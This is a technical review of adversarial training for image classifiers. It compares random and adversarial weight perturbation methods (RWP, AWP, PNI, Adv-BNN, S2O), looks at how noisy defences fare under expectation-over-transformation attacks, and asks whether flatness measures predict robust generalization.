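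The penalty on clean images contributes little to robustness. Without it, PGD-20 accuracy at $\alpha=0.1$ falls by 0.09 points, though clean accuracy falls by 0.76 points.

The new experiments in the 2026 version combine S2O with other methods and not with AWP. The gains under AutoAttack range from very small to fairly large:

| Training method and network | Dataset | Without S2O | With S2O |
|---|---|---|---|
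| Training with a million generated images, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Same | CIFAR-100 | 31.0 | 31.2 |
| AR-AT, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 50.77 | 53.16 |
| Same | CIFAR-100 | 24.18 | 27.09 |
| Plain AT, ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 48.33 | 48.97 |
| Same | Imagenette | 64.20 | 66.40 |
| Plain AT, DeiT-S | CIFAR-10 | 47.26 | 48.36 |
| Same | Imagenette | 60.20 | 63.60 |

AR-AT trains a network to respond similarly to clean and altered images. ViT-B and DeiT-S are vision transformers, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The gains with AR-AT are the most impressive, at 2.39 and 2.91 points, and clean accuracy falls by less than half a point.

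The other large gains are less certain. Every Imagenette result is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if the test used 500 images. In that case, the gains of 2.2 and 3.4 points correspond to 11 and 17 images. In the experiments with generated data, Jin and colleagues trained published networks for five more epochs with S2O. They don't report results for the same networks after five more epochs without it, so the additional training might explain an improvement of 0.2 to 0.4 points.

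### Randomness or regularization?

S2O is the best evidence that the gain doesn't require randomness. It improves on TRADES by about as much as the Taylor terms do, without adding noise to the weights or to the network under attack. On plain AT with a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 47.1% to 48.3% with S2O and to 48.7% with the Taylor terms. Both methods directly compute a penalty on how the network processes clean and altered images.

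Sampled noise could still contribute to the Taylor method through the attack. Images that fool a slightly different network in each batch might be more varied, which could reduce overfitting. Jin and colleagues treat ordinary TRADES as the zeroth-order version of their method, but their algorithm attacks a noisy network and TRADES does not, so we can't separate the effect of the noisy attack from that of the derivative terms using their tables. Training TRADES once with only the noisy attack and once with only the derivative terms would separate the two effects.

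I expect most of the gain would remain without the noise. Noise this small should barely change the loss, and plain RWP had little effect on robust accuracy unless the noise was very large. The sensitivity results also support this, since the gain over TRADES disappeared at the smallest $\eta$ even though the noise was the same at every value. There are other ways of reshaping noise, such as mixing noisy and noise-free gradients or using past gradients to scale the noise. These do keep random draws in the update, but Li and colleagues developed them for ordinary training.

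## What do networks that keep their weight noise at test time show?

Networks that keep their weight noise during prediction often look several points more robust than ordinary adversarially trained networks. Most or all of that gain usually disappears once the attack accounts for the noise, so these networks are weak evidence that random noise leads training to better weights.

RWP and the Taylor method use fixed weights at test time, but the methods in this section draw new weight noise for every prediction. The same image can therefore get different labels on two tries, and the attacker can't know which weights will classify it. Higher robust accuracy could come from better weights, from the randomness itself, or from an attack that the noise has weakened, and only the first would be evidence in favour of RWP.

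Adding weight noise only at test time doesn't make a network robust. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave no robustness, while 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing. Training with the noise restored clean accuracy.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds Gaussian noise to the weights during both training and prediction, and adjusts its strength by gradient descent. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, replace each weight $w_i$ in layer $l$ with

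$$\tilde w_i=w_i+\alpha_l\,\sigma_l\,z_i,\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha_l$ is the trainable noise strength. (The version published at the CVPR conference in 2019 lists He first.) If the layer's weights average about zero, the noise is about $\alpha_l$ times as long as the weight vector, so $\alpha_l$ is roughly the relative size $\gamma$.

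At each training step, the program attacks the noisy network with seven-step PGD. It then updates the weights and every $\alpha_l$ on a loss that gives equal weight to clean and altered images. The derivative for the noise strength is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_l}=\sigma_l\sum_i z_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tilde w_i}.$$

The gradient with respect to $\alpha_l$ is positive when scaling up the sampled noise would raise the loss, and gradient descent then reduces $\alpha_l$. In ordinary training of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, every $\alpha_l$ fell from its starting value of 0.25 to below 0.01. With adversarial training, the first five layers kept values between 0.05 and 0.77, and no other layer exceeded 0.033. The method only worked when the attack was also computed on the noisy network. When Rakin and colleagues left the noise out of the attack, robust accuracy was only 18.11%.

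PNI reached 45.94% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 39.14% for adversarial training without noise. Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.84% to 84.89%. In a ResNet-20 with four times as many channels, robust accuracy rose less, from 46.1% to 49.1%.

### Adv-BNN

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combine this with adversarial training. Every weight has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which doubles the number of parameters, and the program draws $w_j=\mu_j+\sigma_jz_j$ each time it runs the network. Training minimizes

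$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i'),y_i\big)+\frac{c}{n}\sum_j\Big[\ln\frac{s_0}{\sigma_j}+\frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12\Big],$$

where $s_0$ is a fixed noise level and $c$ is at most 1. The term in brackets is the KL divergence between the weight's distribution and a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_0$. It grows without limit as $\sigma_j$ approaches zero, so the noise can't vanish as it can in PNI. To classify an image, the program averages the predicted probabilities over several weight draws, and Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 were enough.

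With a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and an attack bound of 0.035 (about 9/255), robust accuracy rose from 31.1% for plain AT to 45.4% for Adv-BNN, while clean accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.7%. On STL-10, a dataset of 96×96-pixel images in ten classes, robust accuracy at the same bound rose from 27.4% to 37.6%. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 23.0% to 39.3% at a bound of 0.01. These gains are several times larger than AWP's, which is a reason to suspect them.

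### Why one noisy gradient misleads the attack

If the weights are random, the gradient that PGD follows is random too, and a single draw can have the wrong sign. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give the remedy in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker should raise the average loss over the noise, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Each attack step therefore uses

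$$\bar g=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{x'}\,\ell\big(f_{w+v_t}(x'),y\big),$$

with $T$ independent noise draws $v_t$. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Liu and colleagues knew of this problem, but their attack sampled new weights only once per step. They argued that the noise would cancel out over many steps, and found that accuracy barely changed between 20 and 1,000 steps. Rakin and colleagues made a similar argument for PNI, which still beat plain AT after 100 attack steps.

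An example shows why extra steps may not help. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1 and its noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. One draw has the correct sign 63% of the time. Averaging 25 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.6 and raises that rate to 95%.

If the attack starts at the original image and moves the pixel by 2/255 per step within a bound of 8/255, the pixel should end up at one edge of the allowed range. With one draw per step, it keeps moving back and forth, and after many steps it is at the correct edge only about 42% of the time, compared with about 95% for 25 draws per step. Taking more steps averages the signs of the noisy gradients, which is not the same as taking the sign of the average gradient.

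*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging the gradients within an attack rather than averaging the results of many failed attacks. Averaging can't cancel the noise completely because, as Däubener and Fischer (2022) point out in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, the attacker computes the altered image with one set of noise draws and the network classifies it with another. Some of a noisy network's robustness may therefore be real, but it would belong to the random classifier and not to its mean weights.

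### Results with averaged gradients

*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) repeated the STL-10 experiment with averaged gradients and 150 attack steps. It also tuned the plain adversarial training baseline better and trained another Adv-BNN using averaged gradients in the training attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Bound 0.035, one draw per step | Bound 0.035, averaged | Bound 0.07, one draw per step | Bound 0.07, averaged |
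|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT, retuned (no noise) | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, averaged training attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

At the smaller bound, Adv-BNN went from 10.2 points ahead of the original baseline to 0.3 points behind the new one. Averaging the gradients accounts for 7.3 points of that change and the better baseline for 3.2. The new baseline is much less accurate on clean images than the original baseline, which scored 63.2%. Adv-BNN is about as robust as the new baseline at this bound and 6 points more accurate on clean images, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from Adv-BNN.

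The third network is slightly more robust than plain AT at the smaller bound and 2.6 points more robust at the larger one. Zimmermann thinks the choice of training settings might explain this advantage. He tested only STL-10 because of problems with the published code, so he did not check the larger gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

PNI did worse in a similar test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S on all 1,000. They averaged 25 noise draws per attack step for the ResNet and 5 for DeiT-S. With ten steps and five restarts, the ResNet attack needed 1,250 gradients per image instead of 50. These are their results for weight noise with one learned strength per layer:

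| Network and bound | No noise, PGD-10 | PNI, PGD-10 | PNI, averaged PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33 | 44.84 | 40.60 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

The ResNet-50 at 4/255 went from 9.66 points above the baseline under ordinary PGD-10 to 6.44 points below it under the averaged attack. Popovic and colleagues also tried a separate noise strength for each channel or each weight. All twelve of their networks with weight noise beat the baseline under ordinary PGD-10 and fell below it under the averaged attack.

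Rakin and colleagues had run the usual checks for a misleading gradient on PNI and found none of the five warning signs, such as a one-step attack working better than a multi-step one. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes such checks as a requirement for research on randomized defences. The results for PNI show that these checks aren't sufficient without an averaged attack.

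The CIFAR-10 evidence is more favourable to noise. In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) averaged 80 draws per step and still measured 48.65% for PNI and 51.19% for Adv-BNN. Their plain AT baselines ranged from 39.1% to 43.9%, depending on the network, but they don't name the network used in the averaged test. Their main comparison also repeats 54.62 in six cells, across three networks and two methods, which looks like a copying error. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that PNI did about as well as plain AT at most distortion levels under an averaged version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

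The evidence from Popovic and colleagues is stronger because they report matched baselines and the same result on two architectures. But they used a faster adversarial training procedure than Rakin and colleagues, so their results don't settle how much of the original CIFAR-10 gain was real.

### Correlated noise on activations

The more recent paper *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the shape of the noise matters, but applies the noise to activations, not weights. Motivated by the variable responses of neurons in the brain, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and recorded how attacks changed the activations in its second layer. They then added Gaussian noise to that layer with the same covariance as those changes, so the noise was largest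 in the directions that attacks moved the activations most. They froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images.

They compared this full-covariance noise with uncorrelated noise and with noise that was equally strong in every direction. All three had the same average variance. Under AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, accuracy at a bound of 0.16 was 33% with the full covariance, 8% without correlations, 4% with equal strength in every direction and 0% with no noise.

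So the direction of the noise mattered a great deal at equal strength, at least in this layer. In the first layer, uncorrelated noise did better against all but the strongest attacks. Noise shaped by the network's responses to random image noise worked about as well as noise whose directions came from an attack, and at a bound of 0.18 it did better, with 33% accuracy compared with 25%.

Preble and colleagues report no attack that uses averaged gradients, so these accuracies may be too high. The ranking could also be affected, because noise concentrated in the directions an attack uses might disrupt the attack's gradients the most. Ordinary adversarial training still had higher accuracy under PGD at a bound of 0.1, with 74% compared with 57% for correlated noise.

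### Are the weights better once the noise is off?

The most direct test of the weights is to train with noise and then switch it off. The attacker then faces a fixed network, so noise no longer disrupts ordinary PGD. Rakin and colleagues ran this test on seven versions of their CIFAR-10 network. The table gives accuracy in percent under seven-step PGD.

| Network | Plain AT | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
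|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1 | 43.5 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0 | 46.7 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-20, 2 times as wide | 43.1 | 46.1 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-20, 4 times as wide | 46.1 | 49.1 | 43.8 |

With the noise off, PNI was less robust than plain AT in six of the seven networks, and 3.4 points less robust on average. Rakin and colleagues still regard PNI as a regularizer that makes the network more robust, and note that switching off the noise hurts larger networks less. But if PNI had found better weights, we would expect them to beat plain AT without noise, and they did so only in ResNet-56.

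With the noise off, all seven networks had higher clean accuracy than the baseline. We would expect higher clean accuracy and lower robustness from training on weaker attacks, and noisy gradients probably weaken the training attack as they do the test attack. The other experiments fit this explanation. PNI raised clean accuracy in every network that Popovic and colleagues trained, and when Zimmermann averaged the gradients in Adv-BNN's training attack, clean accuracy fell and robustness rose.

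Other explanations are possible. Rakin and colleagues don't say whether their baseline used the same equal mix of clean and altered images, and a baseline trained only on altered images would be more robust for that reason alone. Removing the noise may also have left batch normalization slightly miscalibrated.

The result may not apply to RWP if a weak training attack caused it. Adv-BNN draws new weights at every attack step, and PNI appears to do the same. RWP can use a single shift for both the attack and the update, so its gradients are exact for the shifted network. The noise-off results are therefore evidence against PNI's weights, but only weak evidence against RWP's. They also don't show how RWP compares with AWP, because none of these experiments trained a network with weight shifts chosen by gradient ascent.

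## Does robustness go with average-case or worst-case flatness?

In the most direct comparison, Stutz and colleagues found that robustness, measured by a network's loss under attack, correlated more strongly with average-case flatness (0.85) than with worst-case flatness (0.54). This is puzzling because training against adversarially chosen weight shifts works better than training against random ones. However, much of the correlation probably reflects how far each network had overfitted, and in a much larger study most flatness measures predicted the robust generalization gap poorly. The higher correlation is therefore weak evidence for training with random noise.

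### Measuring flatness on the adversarial loss

Let $\rho_{\text{test}}(w)$ be the robust loss, which is the adversarial loss $\rho(w)$ calculated on test images, and let $V_\gamma$ be the set of weight shifts of relative size at most $\gamma$ in every layer. The two measures are

$$\text{average-case:}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{v\in V_{0.5}}\big[\rho_{\text{test}}(w+v)\big]-\rho_{\text{test}}(w),$$

$$\text{worst-case:}\;\;\max_{v\in V_{0.00075}}\rho_{\text{test}}(w+v)-\rho_{\text{test}}(w).$$

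A lower value means a flatter network on both measures. Because each layer has its own relative limit, rescaling the layers hardly affects either value. When Stutz and colleagues halved or doubled the convolutional weights of an adversarially trained network, its average-case value stayed between 1.21 and 1.36 and its worst-case value stayed between 6.48 and 6.50.

For the average-case measure, the program draws ten random weight shifts for each batch of 128 images and runs a new 20-step PGD attack on each shifted network. For the worst-case measure, it searches for the adversarial images and the weight shift together. Each of 20 steps moves both in the direction that raises the loss, then projects them back within their limits. It repeats the search ten times per batch and keeps the highest loss. This is more thorough than AWP, which by default attacks the images first and then takes one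 weight step.

The paper's main text gives the size of the worst-case shifts as 0.00075, but its appendix gives 0.003 for what appear to be the same values. If 0.003 is correct, the random shifts were 167 times as large as the worst-case ones, not 667 times.

The appendix's worst-case losses also can't all be right if every search allowed weight shifts of the same size and found the true maximum. An attack can only raise the loss on an image, so the highest robust loss within a set of weight shifts must be at least as high as the highest clean loss. For plain AT, the worst weight shift raised the clean loss by 21.05, to about 21.8, but the robust loss by only 6.49, to about 10.4. The searches may have used a size of 0.003 for the clean loss and 0.00075 for the robust loss, or the joint search for the highest robust loss may have fallen far short of the maximum. In either case, the worst-case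 values are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute measurements.

### Which measure follows robustness?

Stutz and colleagues trained more than 60 versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the loss, optimizer, learning rate, data augmentation and other settings. They trained most of them for 150 epochs and measured flatness at the end, without early stopping. Across these networks, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss, which means it accounts for about 72% of the variation. Worst-case flatness accounts for about 29%. Flatness has to be measured on the loss under attack, since average-case flatness of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with robust loss.

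The table shows a selection of the networks. The robust errors are percentages under AutoAttack, so lower is better.

| Training | Robust error, last | Robust error, early stopping | Robust error on training images, last | Average-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 62.8 | 54.6 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AT-AWP | 54.3 | 53.6 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
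| Label noise | 56.2 | 55.5 | 30.0 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 53.4 | 15.8 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 56.9 | 46.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0 | 53.0 | 10.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |

AutoAugment applies strong random changes, such as large translations, to the training images. Label noise assigns random labels to some images in each batch. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer designed to find flat regions.

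AT-AWP is much flatter than plain AT on both measures. But AutoAugment, which doesn't perturb the weights, reaches far lower worst-case sharpness than AWP and about the same robust error. AWP's advantage over other methods therefore can't come from reducing worst-case sharpness the most. In plots along adversarial weight directions, the AT-AWP network even looked particularly sharp.

The early-stopping column makes the correlation less impressive. With early stopping, AWP's lead over plain AT shrinks from 8.5 points to 1.0, or ten of the 1,000 test images. Weight averaging has the lowest early-stopped error in the table, although the same training run ended in one of the sharpest regions. The final flatness values reflect how badly a network had overfitted by epoch 150, but not how robust it was at its best.

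Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping made networks both flatter and more robust, but their main correlation doesn't show whether flatter networks are more robust when all of them were stopped early. They measured eight such networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. These were generally flatter and more robust than the networks they trained themselves, but within the group the average-case trend is reversed. The most robust network had a robust error of 40.8% and the highest (least flat) average-case value, 0.70, while the least robust had an error of 57.6% and a value of 0.30. The rank correlation between robust error and the flatness value is about −0.58 for the average case and 0.14 for the worst case. Eight networks with different architectures and training data are too few to establish a reversed trend, but they don't support the original one.

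The choice of robust loss over robust error also matters. Overfitted networks often have a robust loss near 4, well above the 2.3 of a uniform guess, because they are confidently wrong. Above 2.3, lowering the loss mostly reduces confidence in wrong answers and changes few of the answers. For example, label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, cut robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and the average-case value from 1.21 to 0.65, but robust error only fell from 62.8% to 61.2%.

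Part of the correlation may therefore come from confidence alone. Doubling the weights and biases of a network's last layer doubles its outputs but doesn't change its predicted labels. On a confidently misclassified image, the loss roughly doubles, and so does the rise in loss under a weight shift of the same relative size. The network then looks both less robust and sharper, although it makes the same mistakes. The per-layer limits don't correct for this, since they only protect against rescalings that leave the outputs unchanged.

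### Why does AWP work if average-case flatness is the better guide?

A flatness measure can correlate with robustness across trained networks without being a good target for training. RWP is meant to improve average-case flatness, but it flattened the loss landscape only when the noise was large enough to ruin the fit to the training images. Stutz and colleagues didn't train any networks with RWP, so we can't tell from their data whether it would have lowered the average-case value at a useful noise level.

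**Worst-case flatness may be harder to measure.** Stutz and colleagues found a clear relationship between average-case flatness and robust loss at every perturbation size they tried, from 0.25 to 1. For worst-case flatness, the relationship was pronounced at 0.00075, apart from a few outliers including AT-AWP, but weaker at 0.003 and 0.005. Training the plain AT network a second time changed its worst-case flatness value from 6.49 to 5.1.

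Measurement noise lowers a correlation, but probably not by this much. To reduce a true correlation of 0.85 to 0.54 on its own, noise would have to make up about 60% of the variance in the worst-case values. The difference between the two training runs suggests that the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 3.5 for the values across networks, so it makes up less than a tenth of the variance. This estimate relies on a single repeated run, and other networks may vary more.

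**A gradient step may be an efficient way to reduce average-case sharpness.** AWP lowered the average-case value by 71% and the worst-case value by 59%, even though it directly targets only the worst case. This makes sense if a few steep directions account for most of the total curvature. In the earlier illustrative network, halving the curvature in the 100 steep directions would also halve the average rise in loss under random noise. Equally strong random steps make the updates much noisier, so AWP could be better than RWP even if only average-case flatness mattered.

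I find this plausible, but the argument relies on a quadratic approximation that is doubtful for random shifts half as long as the weight vector. The results for different AWP sizes don't fit it well either:

| AWP size $\gamma$ | Robust error, last | Robust error, early stopping | Robust error on training images, last | Average-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain AT) | 62.8 | 54.6 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
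| 0.001 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 1.44 | 13.82 |
| 0.005 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 31.8 | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 |

At $\gamma=0.001$, the AWP network is sharper than the plain AT network on both measures, yet its final robust error is 4.1 points lower. AWP can apparently reduce robust overfitting without making the network flatter.

**Flatness and robustness may both reflect less fitting of the training set.** Across the four AWP networks, robust error on the training images rises from 10.7% to 43.1% as the final test error falls from 62.8% to 54.3%. Neither of the other two explanatory columns matches the order of the test errors. Stutz and colleagues also found, more widely, that methods avoiding robust overfitting generally did so by not converging on the training images. AutoAugment, AWP and label noise all make the training images harder to fit and give flatter networks.

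Flatness explains the gap between training and test robustness better than it explains test robustness. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, the final network had a robust error of 37.8% on the training images, an average-case value of 0.44 and a worst-case value of 0.90. It was flat and had not fitted the training set closely, but its robust error on test images was 62.9%, about the same as plain AT's. AT-AWP at $\gamma=0.01$ fitted the training images slightly less well, and its robust test error was 8.6 points lower. AWP must therefore do more than limit how closely the network fits the training images, and neither flatness measure shows what else it does.

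Worst-case flatness is the better guide to robustness for **weight clipping**, which caps the magnitude of every weight at a fixed limit after each update. As Stutz and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.025 to 0.005, robust error fell from 60.4% to 56.5%. Worst-case flatness improved from 8.61 to 4.58, but average-case flatness worsened from 0 to 0.41. They conclude that a method needs at least some flatness of either kind to be robust, which is a much weaker claim than saying robustness depends on average-case flatness.

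The PAC-Bayes bound in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also concerns the average rise in loss under random noise, although AWP replaces this average with the maximum. The average is close to the average-case measure, but it uses the training images and counts errors instead of using cross-entropy. However, the bound is too loose to be informative at the noise sizes in question. Its complexity term is at least $4\sqrt{K/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $K=\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is the KL divergence between the noisy weights and a Gaussian centred on zero. With 10 million weights and noise half as long as the weight vector, $K$ is 20 million. For 50,000 training images, the term is then at least 80, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound therefore can't explain why average-case flatness had the higher correlation.

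### Does flatness predict the gap across many networks?

Robustness mostly doesn't go with either average-case or worst-case flatness. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of eight settings, including architecture (three options), training method (four), batch size (four), and whether they used AWP, data augmentation, additional data and early stopping. The robust generalization gap under PGD-10 ranged from 0 to 70 points.

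They compared the gap with each measure using Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$. It is based on how often, in a pair of networks, the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. If this is true of every pair, $\tau$ is 1, and if it is true of none, $\tau$ is −1. A value of −0.78 means that in about 89% of pairs, the network with the higher value has the smaller gap.

The last column of the table shows the average $\tau$ within groups of networks that had nearly the same loss on adversarial training images.

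| Measure, calculated on training images | $\tau$ with the gap, all networks | $\tau$ with the gap, similar training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on adversarial images | −0.78 | −0.12 |
| Length of the loss gradient with respect to the clean image | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Worst-case sharpness on adversarial images | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Same, scale-invariant version | −0.25 | 0.01 |

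The training loss predicts the gap far better than any flatness measure in the table. Networks that reduced their adversarial training loss the most had the largest gaps. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, the correlations between flatness and the gap almost disappeared. This supports the view that flatness mainly reflects how closely a network fits its training images.

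The negative signs for worst-case sharpness mean that sharper networks tended to have slightly smaller gaps, contrary to the usual expectation. The average-case measure shows the same pattern if Kim and colleagues kept the convention that lower values are flatter. The effect was clearest for worst-case sharpness in networks that fitted the training set well and were trained without early stopping.

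One flatness measure did better, reaching a $\tau$ of 0.59 on adversarial images. It is based on how far the weights can shift before accuracy changes sharply. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher $\tau$ to the measure's ability to separate robust networks from non-robust ones. Among networks with similar training loss, its $\tau$ was −0.19.

These results don't directly contradict those of Stutz and colleagues, because the two studies relate flatness to different outcomes. Stutz and colleagues mainly compared flatness on test images with robust loss on test images. Kim and colleagues compared flatness on training images with the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. They note that average-case flatness predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts this gap. Stutz and colleagues also found a weaker relationship when they measured flatness on training images, the version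 a developer without test data could use.

The larger study also has a weakness, because some of its networks had no adversarial training. These networks had almost no robustness on either set, and so almost no gap, but their adversarial loss was very high. Including them probably strengthens the correlation between training loss and the gap. When Kim and colleagues calculated $\tau$ separately for each training method, it averaged −0.58 for training loss, with a standard deviation of 0.39 between methods, and −0.24 for average-case flatness. Training loss is still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

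They also tested more than 100 networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They single out the loss, the margin between the true label and its rivals, and the length of the input gradient as consistent across all three datasets, but they don't name any flatness measure. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still describes finding a reliable predictor as a challenging task.

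Tests in ordinary training have also given mixed results. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that none predicted generalization reliably in every setting. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile, because modest changes in training can alter them while barely affecting generalization. In the large-scale experiments of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization and robustness. In adversarial training, by contrast, Stutz and colleagues had found that weight decay and AutoAugment made the network flatter.

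*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It reports rank correlations above 0.58 between a new flatness measure and the ordinary generalization gap. The correlation held for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under four data augmentation settings, including AutoAugment and mixup. In the same paper, training with more wrong labels led to sharper networks, whereas label noise made the adversarially trained networks of Stutz and colleagues flatter. This may be because Stutz and colleagues drew new random labels for every batch, so their networks could not memorize the wrong labels as they could if the labels stayed fixed.

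## Does the comparison come out the same way in ordinary training?

In ordinary training, plain RWP usually improves accuracy less than SAM does, but modified versions match or beat SAM on several networks. Ordinary training takes less compute because it doesn't attack the images, so researchers can try many more kinds of weight perturbation than in adversarial training.

Evidence from ordinary training is relevant because the weight step is nearly the same. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) describes AWP and SAM as almost identical algorithms. But the evidence is indirect because it concerns accuracy on unattacked images or tolerance to noise in the weights.

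Ordinary training also has no robust overfitting to prevent, whereas in adversarial training preventing it accounts for most of AWP's benefit at the last checkpoint. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, SAM cut the test error from 4.75% to 3.94%, and the best and last checkpoints differed by at most 0.1 percentage points with or without SAM.

### Why does large random noise hold training back?

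Random shifts must be long to have much effect on the loss, and Li and colleagues prove a bound on how such shifts affect training. They assume noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights and a learning rate that falls as $\eta_0/\sqrt t$. After $T$ updates,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\le\frac{2\,(L(w_0)-L^*)}{\eta_0\sqrt T}+(2SM+S^3\sigma^2d)\,\eta_0\frac{\log T}{\sqrt T}+2S^2\sigma^2d.$$

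Here $L^*$ is the loss at the optimum, $M$ bounds the variance of the batch gradients, and $S$ bounds how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The first two terms shrink towards zero as training continues, but the last term stays the same.

The floor comes from the length of the noise, because moving the weights a distance $\|v\|$ can change the gradient by up to $S\|v\|$. The mean squared length of $v$ is $\sigma^2d$, so with $\sigma=0.01$ and 10 million weights, the noise has a length of about 32.

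This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that training stalls at the floor. It also bounds the gradient of the unshifted loss, which RWP isn't designed to bring to zero. A similar argument gives a floor of $2S^2r^2$ for a gradient step of fixed length $r$, so random noise is no worse than a gradient step of the same length. But noise has to be roughly 100 times longer to raise the loss by the same amount, which makes the floor 10,000 times higher.

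### Two ways to improve random noise

Li and colleagues reduce the floor by mixing the noisy gradient with an ordinary one. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses on two different batches, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta_3\big[\lambda\nabla L_1(w+v)+(1-\lambda)\nabla L_2(w)\big].$$

Only a fraction $\lambda$ of the update contains noise, so the floor falls to $\lambda^2$ times its original height. With their usual $\lambda=0.5$, that is a quarter, so $\sigma$ could double before the floor returned to its original height. In practice they raised $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.015 on CIFAR and from 0.003 to 0.005 on ImageNet with the convolutional networks.

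Their other change scales the noise by past gradients. Ignoring the scaling by filter, the noise on weight $i$ has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\eta s_i}},$$

where $s_i$ is a running sum of that weight's squared gradients, with older ones counting less, and $\eta$ is a constant. If $\eta s_i=15$, the variance falls to a quarter and the standard deviation to a half. Weights with large past gradients therefore get less noise, whereas AWP and SAM move the weights with the largest current gradients the most. The gradient history makes the noise gentler, not more adversarial.

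The table gives clean accuracy in percent. The baseline is plain SGD for the convolutional networks and the AdamW optimizer for the vision transformer, ViT-S/32.

| Training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-S/32 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight perturbation | 76.62 | 68.12 | 78.10 | 82.51 | 96.10 |
| SAM | 77.15 | 68.98 | 80.48 | 84.68 | 96.56 |
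| RWP | 76.77 | 68.40 | 80.21 | 83.67 | 96.01 |
| History-guided RWP | 77.02 | 68.74 | 80.71 | 83.96 | 96.30 |
| Mixed RWP | 77.82 | 69.42 | 81.18 | 84.37 | 96.58 |
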